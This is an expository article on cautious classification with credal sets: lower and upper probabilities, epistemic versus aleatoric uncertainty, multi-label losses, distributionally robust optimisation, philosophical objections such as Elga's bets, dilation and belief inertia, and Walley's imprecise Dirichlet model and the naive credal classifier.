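# Cautious prediction with credal sets and distributionally robust classifiers

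## Predicting with a set of probability distributions

A probabilistic classifier learns from labelled examples and then, for each new case, assigns a probability to every possible answer. For example, it might give a probability of 0.9 that an email is spam and 0.1 that it is not. Cautious prediction replaces this single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set, and commits to an answer only when every distribution in the set supports it.

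Someone tosses a coin ten thousand times, sees heads in about half the tosses, and gives 0.5 as the probability of heads next time. Someone else picks up an unfamiliar coin that may be bent, knows nothing else about it, and also gives 0.5, having no reason to favour either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a similar pair of cases to distinguish the balance of evidence from its weight. The evidence is evenly balanced for both coins, but it has much more weight for the first, and the probability 0.5 doesn't reflect that difference.

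Standard learning methods can lose the same information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe a learner that assigns probabilities to the possible biases of a coin and then averages over them, which is the usual Bayesian way to get one prediction from many candidate models. The average is 1/2 whether the learner considers all biases equally likely or is certain that the coin is fair.

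Sets of probabilities distinguish the two cases. A coin known to be fair gets the set containing only 0.5, though ten thousand tosses would justify only something like 0.49 to 0.51. The strange coin gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. Bayesians can reply that the learner should have kept its full distribution over biases instead of the average, so this example alone doesn't justify using sets.

### From a probability to an answer

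A probability is not yet a decision. To get one, a designer has to state how bad each mistake would be, by means of a loss function ℓ(ŷ, y): the cost of answering ŷ when the truth is y. Write x for the instance (the email, the patient, the image) and p(y | x) for the probability that the classifier gives to outcome y. The expected loss of an answer is its loss averaged over the outcomes, with those probabilities as weights. The optimal prediction is the answer with the smallest expected loss:

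$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y'} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, \ell(y', y)$$

Suppose the outcome is either 1 or 0, and any wrong prediction has a loss of 1. If p is the probability of outcome 1, then predicting 1 has an expected loss of 1 − p and predicting 0 has an expected loss of p. The best prediction is therefore 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it.

That cut-off depends only on the loss. Suppose 1 stands for a disease, and missing it incurs ten times the loss of a false alarm. The expected loss is then 10p for answering 0 and 1 − p for answering 1, so the cut-off drops to 1/11, or about 0.09.

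A classifier that uses one probability distribution per instance is a precise classifier. Unless classes tie, it always predicts a single class, however little data it was trained on.

### The credal set and its bounds

A credal set is a set of probability distributions considered plausible given the evidence. Authors usually assume it is closed and convex. Convexity means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

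Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, define a credal set in a way suited to machine learning. They start with a set of plausible models, each an ordinary probabilistic classifier. Each model predicts a distribution for the instance, and these distributions form the instance's credal set. They note that the single best-fitting model can represent randomness in the outcome, but not how far the model itself may be from the true one. It is hard to decide which models count as plausible, and much of the research on credal classifiers proposes competing ways to do so.

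For any event A, the lower probability is the smallest value that a distribution in the credal set 𝒫 gives to A, and the upper probability is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(A)$$

The two are tied together by a duality. The distribution that makes A most probable also makes its opposite least probable, so

$$\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$$

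and anyone who has the lower probabilities of all events can work out the upper ones.

Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the economics literature, in which an urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3. Blue and yellow each have lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. Their lower probabilities sum to 0, but the lower probability of "blue or yellow" is 2/3.

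The urn also shows that the separate intervals for each colour hold less information than the set they came from. The probabilities of blue and yellow sum to 2/3 in every distribution in the set, but the intervals for blue and yellow alone don't imply this. This loss cannot occur with only two outcomes, because a closed convex set of distributions over two outcomes is an interval.

Skeptical inference accepts only conclusions that hold under every distribution in the credal set. Suppose the plausible probabilities that a label applies run from 0.2 to 0.7, and every mistake has a loss of 1. A classifier that used 0.2 would predict 0, since 0.2 is below 0.5, and one that used 0.7 would predict 1. Because the interval crosses 0.5, neither prediction holds under every distribution, so a skeptical classifier abstains on this label. By duality, the label's absence has probability between 0.3 and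 0.8, which also crosses 0.5.

The two endpoints come from Park and Read (2022), *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions*, which mistakenly describes both as below 0.5. Park and Read are right that a skeptical classifier would withhold the positive label, but it would also withhold the negative one. A precise classifier that averaged the two endpoints would get 0.45 and answer 0, and a user who saw only that answer would not know that one endpoint favored 1.

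The skeptical classifier abstains when different probabilities in the interval would lead to different predictions, which depends on the loss as well as the interval's width. Under the medical loss above, the cut-off is 0.09, so the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.7 lies above it and the classifier predicts 1. If both kinds of error have the same loss, the cut-off is 0.5, and the classifier abstains even on the much narrower interval from 0.48 to 0.52.

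### Two kinds of uncertainty

This kind of abstention responds to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even for someone who knows the true distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but could look up the answer only for the word.

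They also repeat an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may offer 20 per cent as a best guess from little data. The first forecast has high aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. The second looks more informative, although the forecaster knows less when making it.

In a credal set, the spread of the set represents epistemic uncertainty, and each distribution within it represents aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter for a classifier that must answer at once. It matters when the classifier can decline to answer or ask for more data, because more data may reduce epistemic uncertainty but will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

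The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting, though. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when each instance is described by a single feature. In the region of overlap the class looks random, and more examples won't make it predictable. Adding a second feature separates the classes cleanly. This removes the aleatoric uncertainty but increases the epistemic uncertainty, because the richer problem takes more data to learn.

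Their second caveat is that learners usually assume they are searching among the right kind of models, although this is itself part of the uncertainty. A credal set drawn from one family of models inherits that assumption. If every model in the family is badly wrong about an instance in the same way, the set will be narrow and wrong.

Recent work questions whether the two categories are well defined. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual view contains contradictions and proposes a replacement. *Position* (2025), a critique written with language-model agents in mind, finds that rival definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even for a coin. Suppose a learner is sure that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, but has no idea which. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if it means disagreement among candidate models, but far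 from maximal if it means how many candidates remain, because the learner has ruled out every bias in between. A convex credal set cannot distinguish this learner from a completely ignorant one, because a convex set that contains 0 and 1 as probabilities of heads must also contain every value between them.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that "lack of knowledge" and "reducible with more training data" cannot both define epistemic uncertainty. The proof constructs a prediction problem in which the outcome depends on a hidden quantity. Anyone who knew that quantity could predict the outcome with certainty, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. No amount of data from the distribution in which the classifier operates gives any information about that quantity, but one observation of a different kind removes the uncertainty completely.

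These points limit what a user may conclude from a wide interval, but they don't affect the mathematics of credal sets, which requires only a set of distributions and a loss function. A wide interval is a reason to suspect that evidence is missing, and collecting more of the same data may never supply it.

### Several labels at once

So far each instance has had one unknown, but in multi-label classification a classifier predicts whether each of m labels applies. A news article, for example, may be about politics, sport, both or neither. The answer is a vector of m zeros and ones. There are 2^m such vectors, which means eight for three labels and more than a million for twenty. A full probability distribution assigns a probability to every vector, and a credal set is a set of such distributions.

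A cautious classifier also needs a way to give a partial answer, usually a partial vector in which each label is marked 1, 0 or * (abstention). For example, (1, *, 0) stands for the complete vectors 100 and 110. Partial vectors cannot represent every set of complete vectors. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022) point out in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* that a classifier that has concluded that exactly one of two labels applies has to mark both with stars, which readmits the two vectors it had excluded.

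The two most common losses in the literature are Hamming loss, which is the number of labels predicted wrongly, and zero-one loss, which is 0 if the entire vector is correct and 1 otherwise. Park and Read illustrate the choice between them with a patient who may have diabetes, hypertension or Covid-19. In a medical record that doctors will consult later, each entry is useful by itself, so Hamming loss or something like it is suitable. In a diagnosis where the first two conditions make the third more dangerous, the combination matters, so zero-one loss is more suitable.

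The two losses can demand different answers from the same distribution, and Park and Read supply a small table that proves it. They give four of the eight vectors for three labels a positive probability and the other four none. Here are their figures with the expected scores turned into expected losses:

| Vector | Probability | Expected Hamming loss | Expected zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | **1.17** | 1 |
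| 001 | 0.333 | 1.50 | **0.667** |
| 010 | 0.250 | 1.33 | 0.750 |
| 011 | 0 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 1.33 | 0.750 |
| 101 | 0 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 110 | 0.167 | 1.50 | 0.833 |
| 111 | 0 | 1.83 | 1 |

Summing the probabilities of the rows in which each label applies gives label probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.33. All three are below one half, so thresholding each label gives 000, which has the lowest expected Hamming loss in the table. This vector has probability zero, so it always contains at least one wrong label, but it has fewer wrong labels on average than any other vector. The most probable vector, 001, is the best prediction under zero-one loss.

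Expected Hamming loss is the sum of the error probabilities of the m labels, so a classifier can minimize it by minimizing each label's error probability separately. This requires only the marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each label taken alone. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) stresses that this holds whether or not the labels are independent. Expected zero-one loss is 1 minus the probability of the predicted vector, so the best prediction is the most probable vector, and finding it generally requires knowing how the labels depend on one another.

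Binary relevance, the simplest multi-label method, models each label separately and treats the labels as independent given the instance. Applied to the marginals in the table, it would give 000 a probability of about 0.23 (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.67), the highest of the eight vectors. This error does no harm under Hamming loss, but under zero-one loss the method would predict 000, which cannot occur.

Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) generalized this observation in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, warning that whether it helps to model the dependence between labels depends on the loss. Experiments still show this pattern. In *MLCBART* (2026), which introduces a multi-label method built from Bayesian regression trees, the new joint method had the best results on exact match, while methods that treat each label alone generally did better on Hamming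 loss. A claim that one multi-label classifier beats another means little unless the loss is specified. The same holds for cautious classifiers, which must also decide where to abstain.

### Where the ideas came from

People have long doubted that a single number can represent every probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, and the statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to an interval. From the 1970s onwards, the philosopher Isaac Levi developed the idea of representing belief as a convex set of probability functions. Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, gave the field much of its theory and popularised its name.

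In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) distinguished two readings of the set that people tended to confuse. On the first, a person has a single exact probability, and the set lists the guesses about what it is. On the second, which was Levi's own, no single distribution is the right one to hold, and every member of the set is permissible for calculating expected values. Machine-learning papers are often closer to the first reading, although the set used by Löhr and colleagues lists candidates for the true distribution in the world rather than for a person's own probability.

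A second line of descent runs through statistics and operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the term "distributional robustness" to the statistician Peter Huber, who studied data that come mostly from the expected distribution but partly from an arbitrary contaminating one. In operations research they credit Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Robust optimization, which began with a paper of 1973, drops probabilities altogether and prepares for the worst value in a set. Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, puts the probabilities back and prepares for the worst distribution:

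$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(\theta, Z)\right]$$

Here θ is the decision (in machine learning, the model's settings), Z is the uncertain data, and 𝒫 is called the ambiguity set.

An ambiguity set and a credal set can be the same mathematical object, so "distributionally robust" has come to have two uses. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke use the phrase for inference that uses a set of distributions at prediction time. They remark that the usual distributionally robust methods return a single minimax answer and are "cautious yet not skeptic". Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead uses the set during training. A hospital might train a model against every distribution close to its past records, so that the model still performs well if next year's patients differ somewhat. The trained model is normally a precise classifier. For a new patient, it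 may output a probability of 0.55 and predict 1, while a credal classifier built from the same records might output a range of 0.2 to 0.7 and leave the decision to a doctor.

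## Does a set say more than a single posterior?

Philosophers treat the choice between one distribution and a set of distributions as a question of whether a reasonable person's degree of belief must always be a single number or can be a range.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against using a range of probabilities, but first describes a case that seems to favour one. A stranger on the street pulls toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then more toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? An unfamiliar coin's two matching sides make 0.5 a tempting answer, but the bag has no such symmetry and nobody has statistics on what such strangers carry, so 18, 54 and 91 per cent all look arbitrary. A range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems more honest, and Elga quotes people who hold this view.

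Isaac Levi thought that refusing to name a number could come from a "clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant one. Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision in probabilities. The philosopher James Joyce argued that a person with incomplete evidence should keep every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude, instead of dividing the probability evenly. Elga stresses that, on this view, even someone with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on a number given the same evidence.

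Evidence can also fix some probabilities and leave others open. Suppose two labels each have a probability of 0.6 and nobody knows how they are related. The probability that both apply can then be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, by a standard bound given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Assuming independence would make it 0.36, but nothing in the evidence supports that assumption.

### Equal, or not comparable

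A person who prefers neither of two options may consider them equal or may be unable to compare them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan insisted on distinguishing the first case, indifference, from the second, indecision. Behaviourists answer that the distinction doesn't affect what the person does, since they have to take one of the options anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a set and a single probability differ in how they respond to small improvements in an option. Suppose the options are $45 in cash and a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste. Someone whose probability is exactly 0.45 values the two equally, so they would prefer the cash if it rose by a dollar. For someone with the range from 10 to 80 per cent, the ticket's expected value runs from $10 to $80. Both $45 and $46 lie inside that range, so the extra dollar still doesn't determine which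 option to choose.

In betting, too, a person with a single probability must find at least one side of any bet acceptable, because the expected gains of the two sides sum to zero. A person with a range of probabilities can decline both sides, which seems to be what suspending judgement involves.

### A posterior over distributions acts like its mean

A Bayesian may see no need for a set even when evidence is limited. If a label's probability might be 0.2 or 0.7, she gives each value a weight, and the spread of the resulting posterior reflects her uncertainty. The posterior contains more information than the set of values alone because it also includes the weights.

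For a single prediction, though, the spread has no effect. Call the candidate distributions p₁, …, pₖ and their weights μ₁, …, μₖ, which sum to 1. The expected loss of an answer ŷ is its expected loss under each candidate, averaged with those weights, and the sums can change places:

$$\sum_{i} \mu_i \sum_{y} p_i(y)\,\ell(\hat{y}, y) \;=\; \sum_{y} \Big(\sum_{i} \mu_i\, p_i(y)\Big)\,\ell(\hat{y}, y) \;=\; \sum_{y} p^{*}(y)\,\ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

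Here p* is the weighted mean of the candidates. The weights affect the result only through p*, so two posteriors with the same mean give the same ranking of answers.

Suppose a Bayesian gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.7 as the probability that the correct answer is 1, and every mistake has a loss of 1. Answering 1 has an expected loss of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55, and answering 0 has an expected loss of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.45. She therefore answers 0, exactly as she would if ten thousand earlier cases had shown the probability to be 0.45. Her answer also depends on the weights. If she put more than 60 per cent of the weight on 0.7, the mean would exceed 0.5 and she would answer 1.

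This algebra also rules out a well-known pattern of choice. With the urn of red, blue and yellow marbles described earlier, many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. No single distribution allows both, and a posterior over the urn's contents reduces to a single distribution. Credal sets can represent such choices if the decision rule penalises unknown odds. It is less clear whether people ought to choose this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one rival explanation, that people suspect anyone offering a bet of having rigged it.

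Bayesians have good answers, the simplest of which is that 0.45 is the right number for one prediction. A Bayesian expects the answer 0 to be wrong 45 per cent of the time, whether or not she knows why, and taking the spread into account won't lower that figure.

The spread does matter when she can gather data. Suppose she can find out which of the two probabilities is correct before answering. If it is 0.2, she will answer 0, with an expected loss of 0.2. If it is 0.7, she will answer 1, with an expected loss of 0.3. The average is 0.25, so finding out reduces her expected loss by 0.20. Someone who already knows that the probability is 0.45 can't reduce their expected loss this way.

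The weight of evidence also affects how far a new observation moves a probability. If a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, seeing one head raises their probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. If they have already seen fifty heads in a hundred tosses, another head raises it only from 1/2 to about 0.505. Philosophers call this resistance to change resilience, and Bayesians can use it to represent the weight of evidence without a credal set.

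When an answer covers several labels, uncertainty about the model appears as dependence between them. For example, two models may both treat two labels as independent, with one giving each label a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. Their equal-weight average gives each label 1/2 but gives both together a probability of 5/18, more than the 1/4 that independence would imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these numbers to argue against averaging a group's opinions, because the average loses an independence that every member accepted. But the dependence makes sense for a learner who doesn't know which model is right, because seeing one label is evidence for the model that makes the other more likely. A convex credal set that contains both models must also contain their average, so it doesn't preserve the independence either.

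Bayesians can also abstain by assigning a loss to leaving the label blank. If that loss is 0.4, a blank has a lower expected loss than either answer in the example. But the same is true for someone who knows that the probability is exactly 0.45. To abstain in one case and answer in the other, a designer needs a rule that uses the spread of the posterior as well as its mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that any such rule departs from orthodox theory as much as a credal set does.

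So a set doesn't contain information that a posterior lacks. Its advocates propose a different way to act on ignorance that doesn't require weights nobody can justify, but they have to justify the set's boundaries instead. If the evidence is too thin to fix a probability of 0.45, it is hard to see how it could fix endpoints of exactly 0.1 and 0.8. The philosopher Jon Williamson takes this as a reason to use a single probability. Sets are also harder to grade. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) stresses that no numerical score for them is strictly proper, where a strictly proper score always makes an honest report the uniquely best one.

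### Two bets and a sure five dollars

Elga argues that nobody can explain how a range of probabilities should guide action. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Someone offers the two bets in quick succession to a person who cares only about money, knows that both are coming and learns nothing about the weather in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

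If the probability of H is p, the expected gain is 15 − 25p for bet A and 25p − 10 for bet B. Bet A is attractive when p is below 0.6, and bet B when p is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a single probability never turns down both bets. With the range from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A's expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10, so each bet seems optional when considered separately. The person may then refuse both and forgo a guaranteed $5. Elga regards this as plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for that view.

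The person could avoid the problem by following a stricter rule and betting according to the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent. She would then value the $100 toothpaste ticket at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45 per cent, it is also too thin to justify that price, and the range no longer has a purpose.

Elga also considers two ways to link the choices, and objects to both. The first is that refusing bet A narrows the range to between 60 and 80 per cent, which makes bet B attractive. By the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho should make someone confident that it will rain. The second is that a person who refuses bet A commits herself to accepting bet B. Elga replies that when she decides on bet B, her beliefs and the possible payoffs are the same as if she had never heard of bet A, and he sees no reason why a person who cares only about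 money should treat the two situations differently.

Levi accepted that a person may refuse both bets, which Elga finds absurd. Levi thought a person need not use the same permissible distribution for both decisions. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, also defend rules that permit, but don't require, refusing both bets. They add that if Elga's reasoning worked, it would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

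Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, later concedes that his argument fails against one existing rule, gamma-maximin, which picks the option whose worst expected result over the set is best. Suppose a person follows this rule and foresees her own later choices. If she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, because the pair guarantees $5 while bet A alone could have an expected loss. If she refuses bet A, she will refuse bet B too and gain nothing. She therefore takes both bets. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes another rule that gives the right result for these bets, then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

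The argument shows a danger in judging connected decisions one at a time. It seems less damaging for someone designing a prediction system, who can compare whole policies in advance. Taking both bets is better than refusing both under every distribution in the set, so even a skeptical comparison of policies rules out refusing both.

### When learning widens the range

Elga points out that gamma-maximin sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information. They may do so because of dilation, which occurs when the bounds on an event's probability widen after an observation, whatever its result. Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed dilation in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

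A coin puzzle by the philosopher Roger White makes this vivid, and a simplified version is easy to compute. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. X is an unrelated event with an unknown probability q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A truthful observer announces only whether the two "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and X is true, or the coin landed tails and X is false. The probability of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for every q. Then

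$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12} = q, \qquad P(\text{heads} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{\tfrac12 (1-q)}{\tfrac12} = 1 - q$$

Before the announcement, the probability of heads is exactly ½ under every distribution in the set. Afterwards it ranges from 0 to 1, whether the observer announces a match or a mismatch.

White objects that a person who knows she will soon have the whole interval ought to have it already. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, raise a more practical problem: dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth acquiring before a decision. Suppose a bet on heads wins $15 or loses $10. Its expected gain is $2.50 before the announcement. Afterwards it could be anything from −$10 to $15, and a gamma-maximin bettor turns the bet down. If she foresees this,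 she will pay up to $2.50 not to hear the announcement. A Bayesian who spreads her belief evenly over q still gives heads a probability of ½ after the announcement and takes the bet.

Defenders reply that the announcement is relevant unless q, the probability of X, is exactly ½. To someone who thinks q is 0.9, a match is strong evidence for heads. Committee members with different values of q would all give heads a probability of ½ before the announcement and disagree after it, without any of them having made a mistake. The set of probabilities after a match also differs from the set after a mismatch, although both give the same interval for heads. For example, the member with q = 0.9 moves to 0.9 after a match but to 0.1 after a mismatch.

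This reply explains why the range widens, but the bettor still pays to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider whether a different updating rule, or a ban on certain credal sets, would avoid dilation or make it less harmful. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, argue that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so the problem isn't peculiar to sets.

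Dilation also makes the width of an interval an unreliable measure of how much evidence lies behind it, although Walley tentatively suggested using it that way. The coin's probability was exact before anyone collected data, because the coin was fair, and it widened into an interval when evidence arrived. Conflicting evidence causes a similar problem. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the interval may be wide even though there is plenty of testimony.

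### A set that never learns

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. Let π be the prior probability of the 90 per cent hypothesis. After ten heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives it the probability

$$\frac{0.9^{10}\,\pi}{0.9^{10}\,\pi + 0.1^{10}\,(1-\pi)}$$

The ten heads favour this hypothesis by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Anyone who started at π = ½ is now almost certain of it. But a person who started with every π from 0 to 1 still has every value from 0 to 1, an effect called belief inertia. Priors of 0 and 1 don't move, and each value in between is the posterior for some prior. For example, a prior of about one in 3.5 billion rises to ½. More heads wouldn't change this range, and leaving out 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the set still contains priors arbitrarily close to them.

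Walley was not persuaded. He thought that a completely open set and the state it models were both trivial, and he recommended nearly open sets instead. If the prior in the coin example runs from 0.01 to 0.99, three heads raise the lower bound from 0.01 to 0.88. Statisticians have since developed families of priors that start almost open but still allow learning from data.

But the evidence doesn't determine whether to choose 0.01 or 0.0001, and the reason for using a set was to respect the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this as a dilemma for people who think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Either they accept inertia, or they avoid it by means that seem to violate their own principle. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem extends well beyond special cases, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be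 an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of credal sets doesn't have it.

Another proposal changes the updating rule to discard priors that made the observations extremely improbable. Under a prior with π near 0, ten heads had a chance of about one in ten billion, so the rule would discard that prior. Someone still has to choose the cutoff for "extremely improbable".

### What the set stands for

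How serious these objections are depends on what the set represents. Walley takes it to represent betting behavior. The lower probability is the highest price a person will pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she will sell one. Between the two prices she neither buys nor sells. Elga's objection applies directly to this reading, because the range is simply a disposition to refuse bets. Dilation is a problem for it too, since an announcement can make a person withdraw from a bet she was ready to take. The reading also implies that someone with a completely open set will never risk money on either hypothesis, however many heads she sees.

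A set can also describe incomplete belief. It then contains every distribution that fits the comparisons a person has made so far, and leaves the others open. Inertia is less troubling here, because a set that leaves every probability open may only mean that the person has made few comparisons. Elga's bets still matter if there are no further comparisons to find. If instead the person has one exact probability that she can't access, which Levi called the "black box" view, refusing both bets is a mistake, because that probability would favour at least one of them.

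In machine learning, a credal set is most naturally read as a range of defensible models. Dilation is then unsurprising, because models that agree on one question can disagree once new information makes their differences relevant. Elga's bets show the risk of making linked decisions separately. Inertia is the most serious objection here. If a model is defensible whenever the data haven't strictly ruled it out, the set may be so large that no amount of data narrows it. The modeller therefore has to exclude some possibilities before seeing any data, and every cautious prediction will depend on that choice.

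## Building the set from small data

One way to make the set narrow as data accumulate is to limit the prior's weight in advance, while leaving open which outcome it favours. In 1996 Peter Walley proposed a model for counts that does this with a single number, s, and several credal classifiers build on it. They follow a procedure that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, which starts with a set of priors, applies Bayes' rule to each using the same data, and keeps the resulting set of posteriors.

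### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Suppose a learner has seen N cases, n of them in a certain class, and wants the probability that the next case belongs to that class. The usual Bayesian prior for this problem is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a batch of imaginary earlier cases. The batch contains s cases, and a share t of them belongs to the class. Pooling the real and imaginary cases gives

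$$P(\text{class}) = \frac{n + s\,t}{N + s}$$

A Bayesian has to choose both s and t. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. At one extreme none of the imaginary cases belongs to the class, and at the other they all do, so the probability runs from

$$\frac{n}{N+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{n+s}{N+s}$$

With s = 2, the interval runs from 0 to 1 before any data arrive. If three of the first five cases belong to the class, it runs from 3/7 to 5/7, or about 0.43 to 0.71. If 300 of the first 500 do, the observed frequency is still 0.6, but the interval runs from about 0.598 to 0.602. If every mistake has a loss of 1, a skeptical classifier abstains after five cases, because the interval contains 0.5, and predicts the class after 500.

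The interval has width s/(N + s), which falls from 1 when N = 0 to one half when N = s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, therefore interprets s as the number of observations needed to halve the imprecision.

A uniform prior would be simpler, but its predictions depend on how the learner groups the outcomes. In Walley's example, someone draws six marbles from a bag and gets blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. A uniform prior adds one imaginary marble for each category. The probability that the next marble is red is then 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", 2/9 if they are red, blue and green, and 2/16 if the learner lists ten colours. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) gives this ambiguity as one reason for using a set of priors. With s = 2, Walley's model gives 1/8 to 3/8 for red under any grouping.

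The model's intervals can be much narrower than confidence intervals. Suppose 255 of 500 cases belong to the class. With s = 2, the interval runs from 0.508 to 0.512, so the classifier predicts the class. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.47 to 0.55, which includes one half. Walley's interval is narrower because it covers the posterior means that different priors give from this sample, but not the spread of each posterior. A classifier that uses the model abstains when the choice of prior could change its answer, but it may still predict a class when a fresh sample could easily have given the opposite answer.

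### How large should s be?

The data can't settle s, because s determines how quickly the learner responds to data. If s is close to 0, one red marble is enough to make the learner almost certain that the next will be red. If s is very large, the interval still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 even after many draws, which brings back the inertia that the model was meant to avoid.

Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2. Bernard supports a value of at least 1 with an example in which a process succeeds 8 times out of 10 and an analyst asks whether its true success rate exceeds one half. Standard significance tests give p-values from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on the rule for ending the experiment and on whether the analyst counts results exactly as extreme as the observed one. In Walley's model with s = 1, the probability that the rate is at most one half covers the same range, so an analyst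 who uses the model doesn't have to pick one of these conventions. The usual 0.05 threshold falls inside this range.

*Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) considers a different criterion, that one observation should halve the imprecision, which again gives s = 1 in the Dirichlet model. The paper acknowledges that this criterion is subjective. It also notes that the interval for a smaller s always lies inside the interval for a larger one. Raising s can therefore turn an answer into an abstention, but not into the opposite answer.

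Even s = 2 can be too small when people have prior knowledge of rare events. Suppose engineers put the probability of a failure between 0.01 and 0.05, and then see none in 50 incidents. If they restrict t to that range and use s = 2, their new range is about 0.0004 to 0.002. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes from a case of this kind that the model with s = 2 learns too fast from zero counts, and argues for using a range of values of s. Letting s run from 2 to 50 would give 0.0004 to 0.025. This range is wider because the data conflict with what the engineers expected, and varying s leaves open how much weight each should get.

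### The naive credal classifier

Most classifiers have to use several features of each case, and the data rarely contain many cases with exactly the same combination. The naive Bayes classifier gets around this by treating the features separately. It counts the training cases in each class c, written n(c), and the cases in that class that have each feature value a, written n(a, c). It then assumes that the features are independent given the class, so that the probability of a class is proportional to a product:

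$$P(c \mid a_1,\dots,a_k) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(a_j \mid c)$$

Zaffalon (2001), in *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier*, combined this method with Walley's model. The naive credal classifier keeps the counts and the independence assumption, and adds s imaginary cases in every possible mix of classes and feature values. Each mix gives an ordinary naive Bayes classifier, and together these classifiers form the set.

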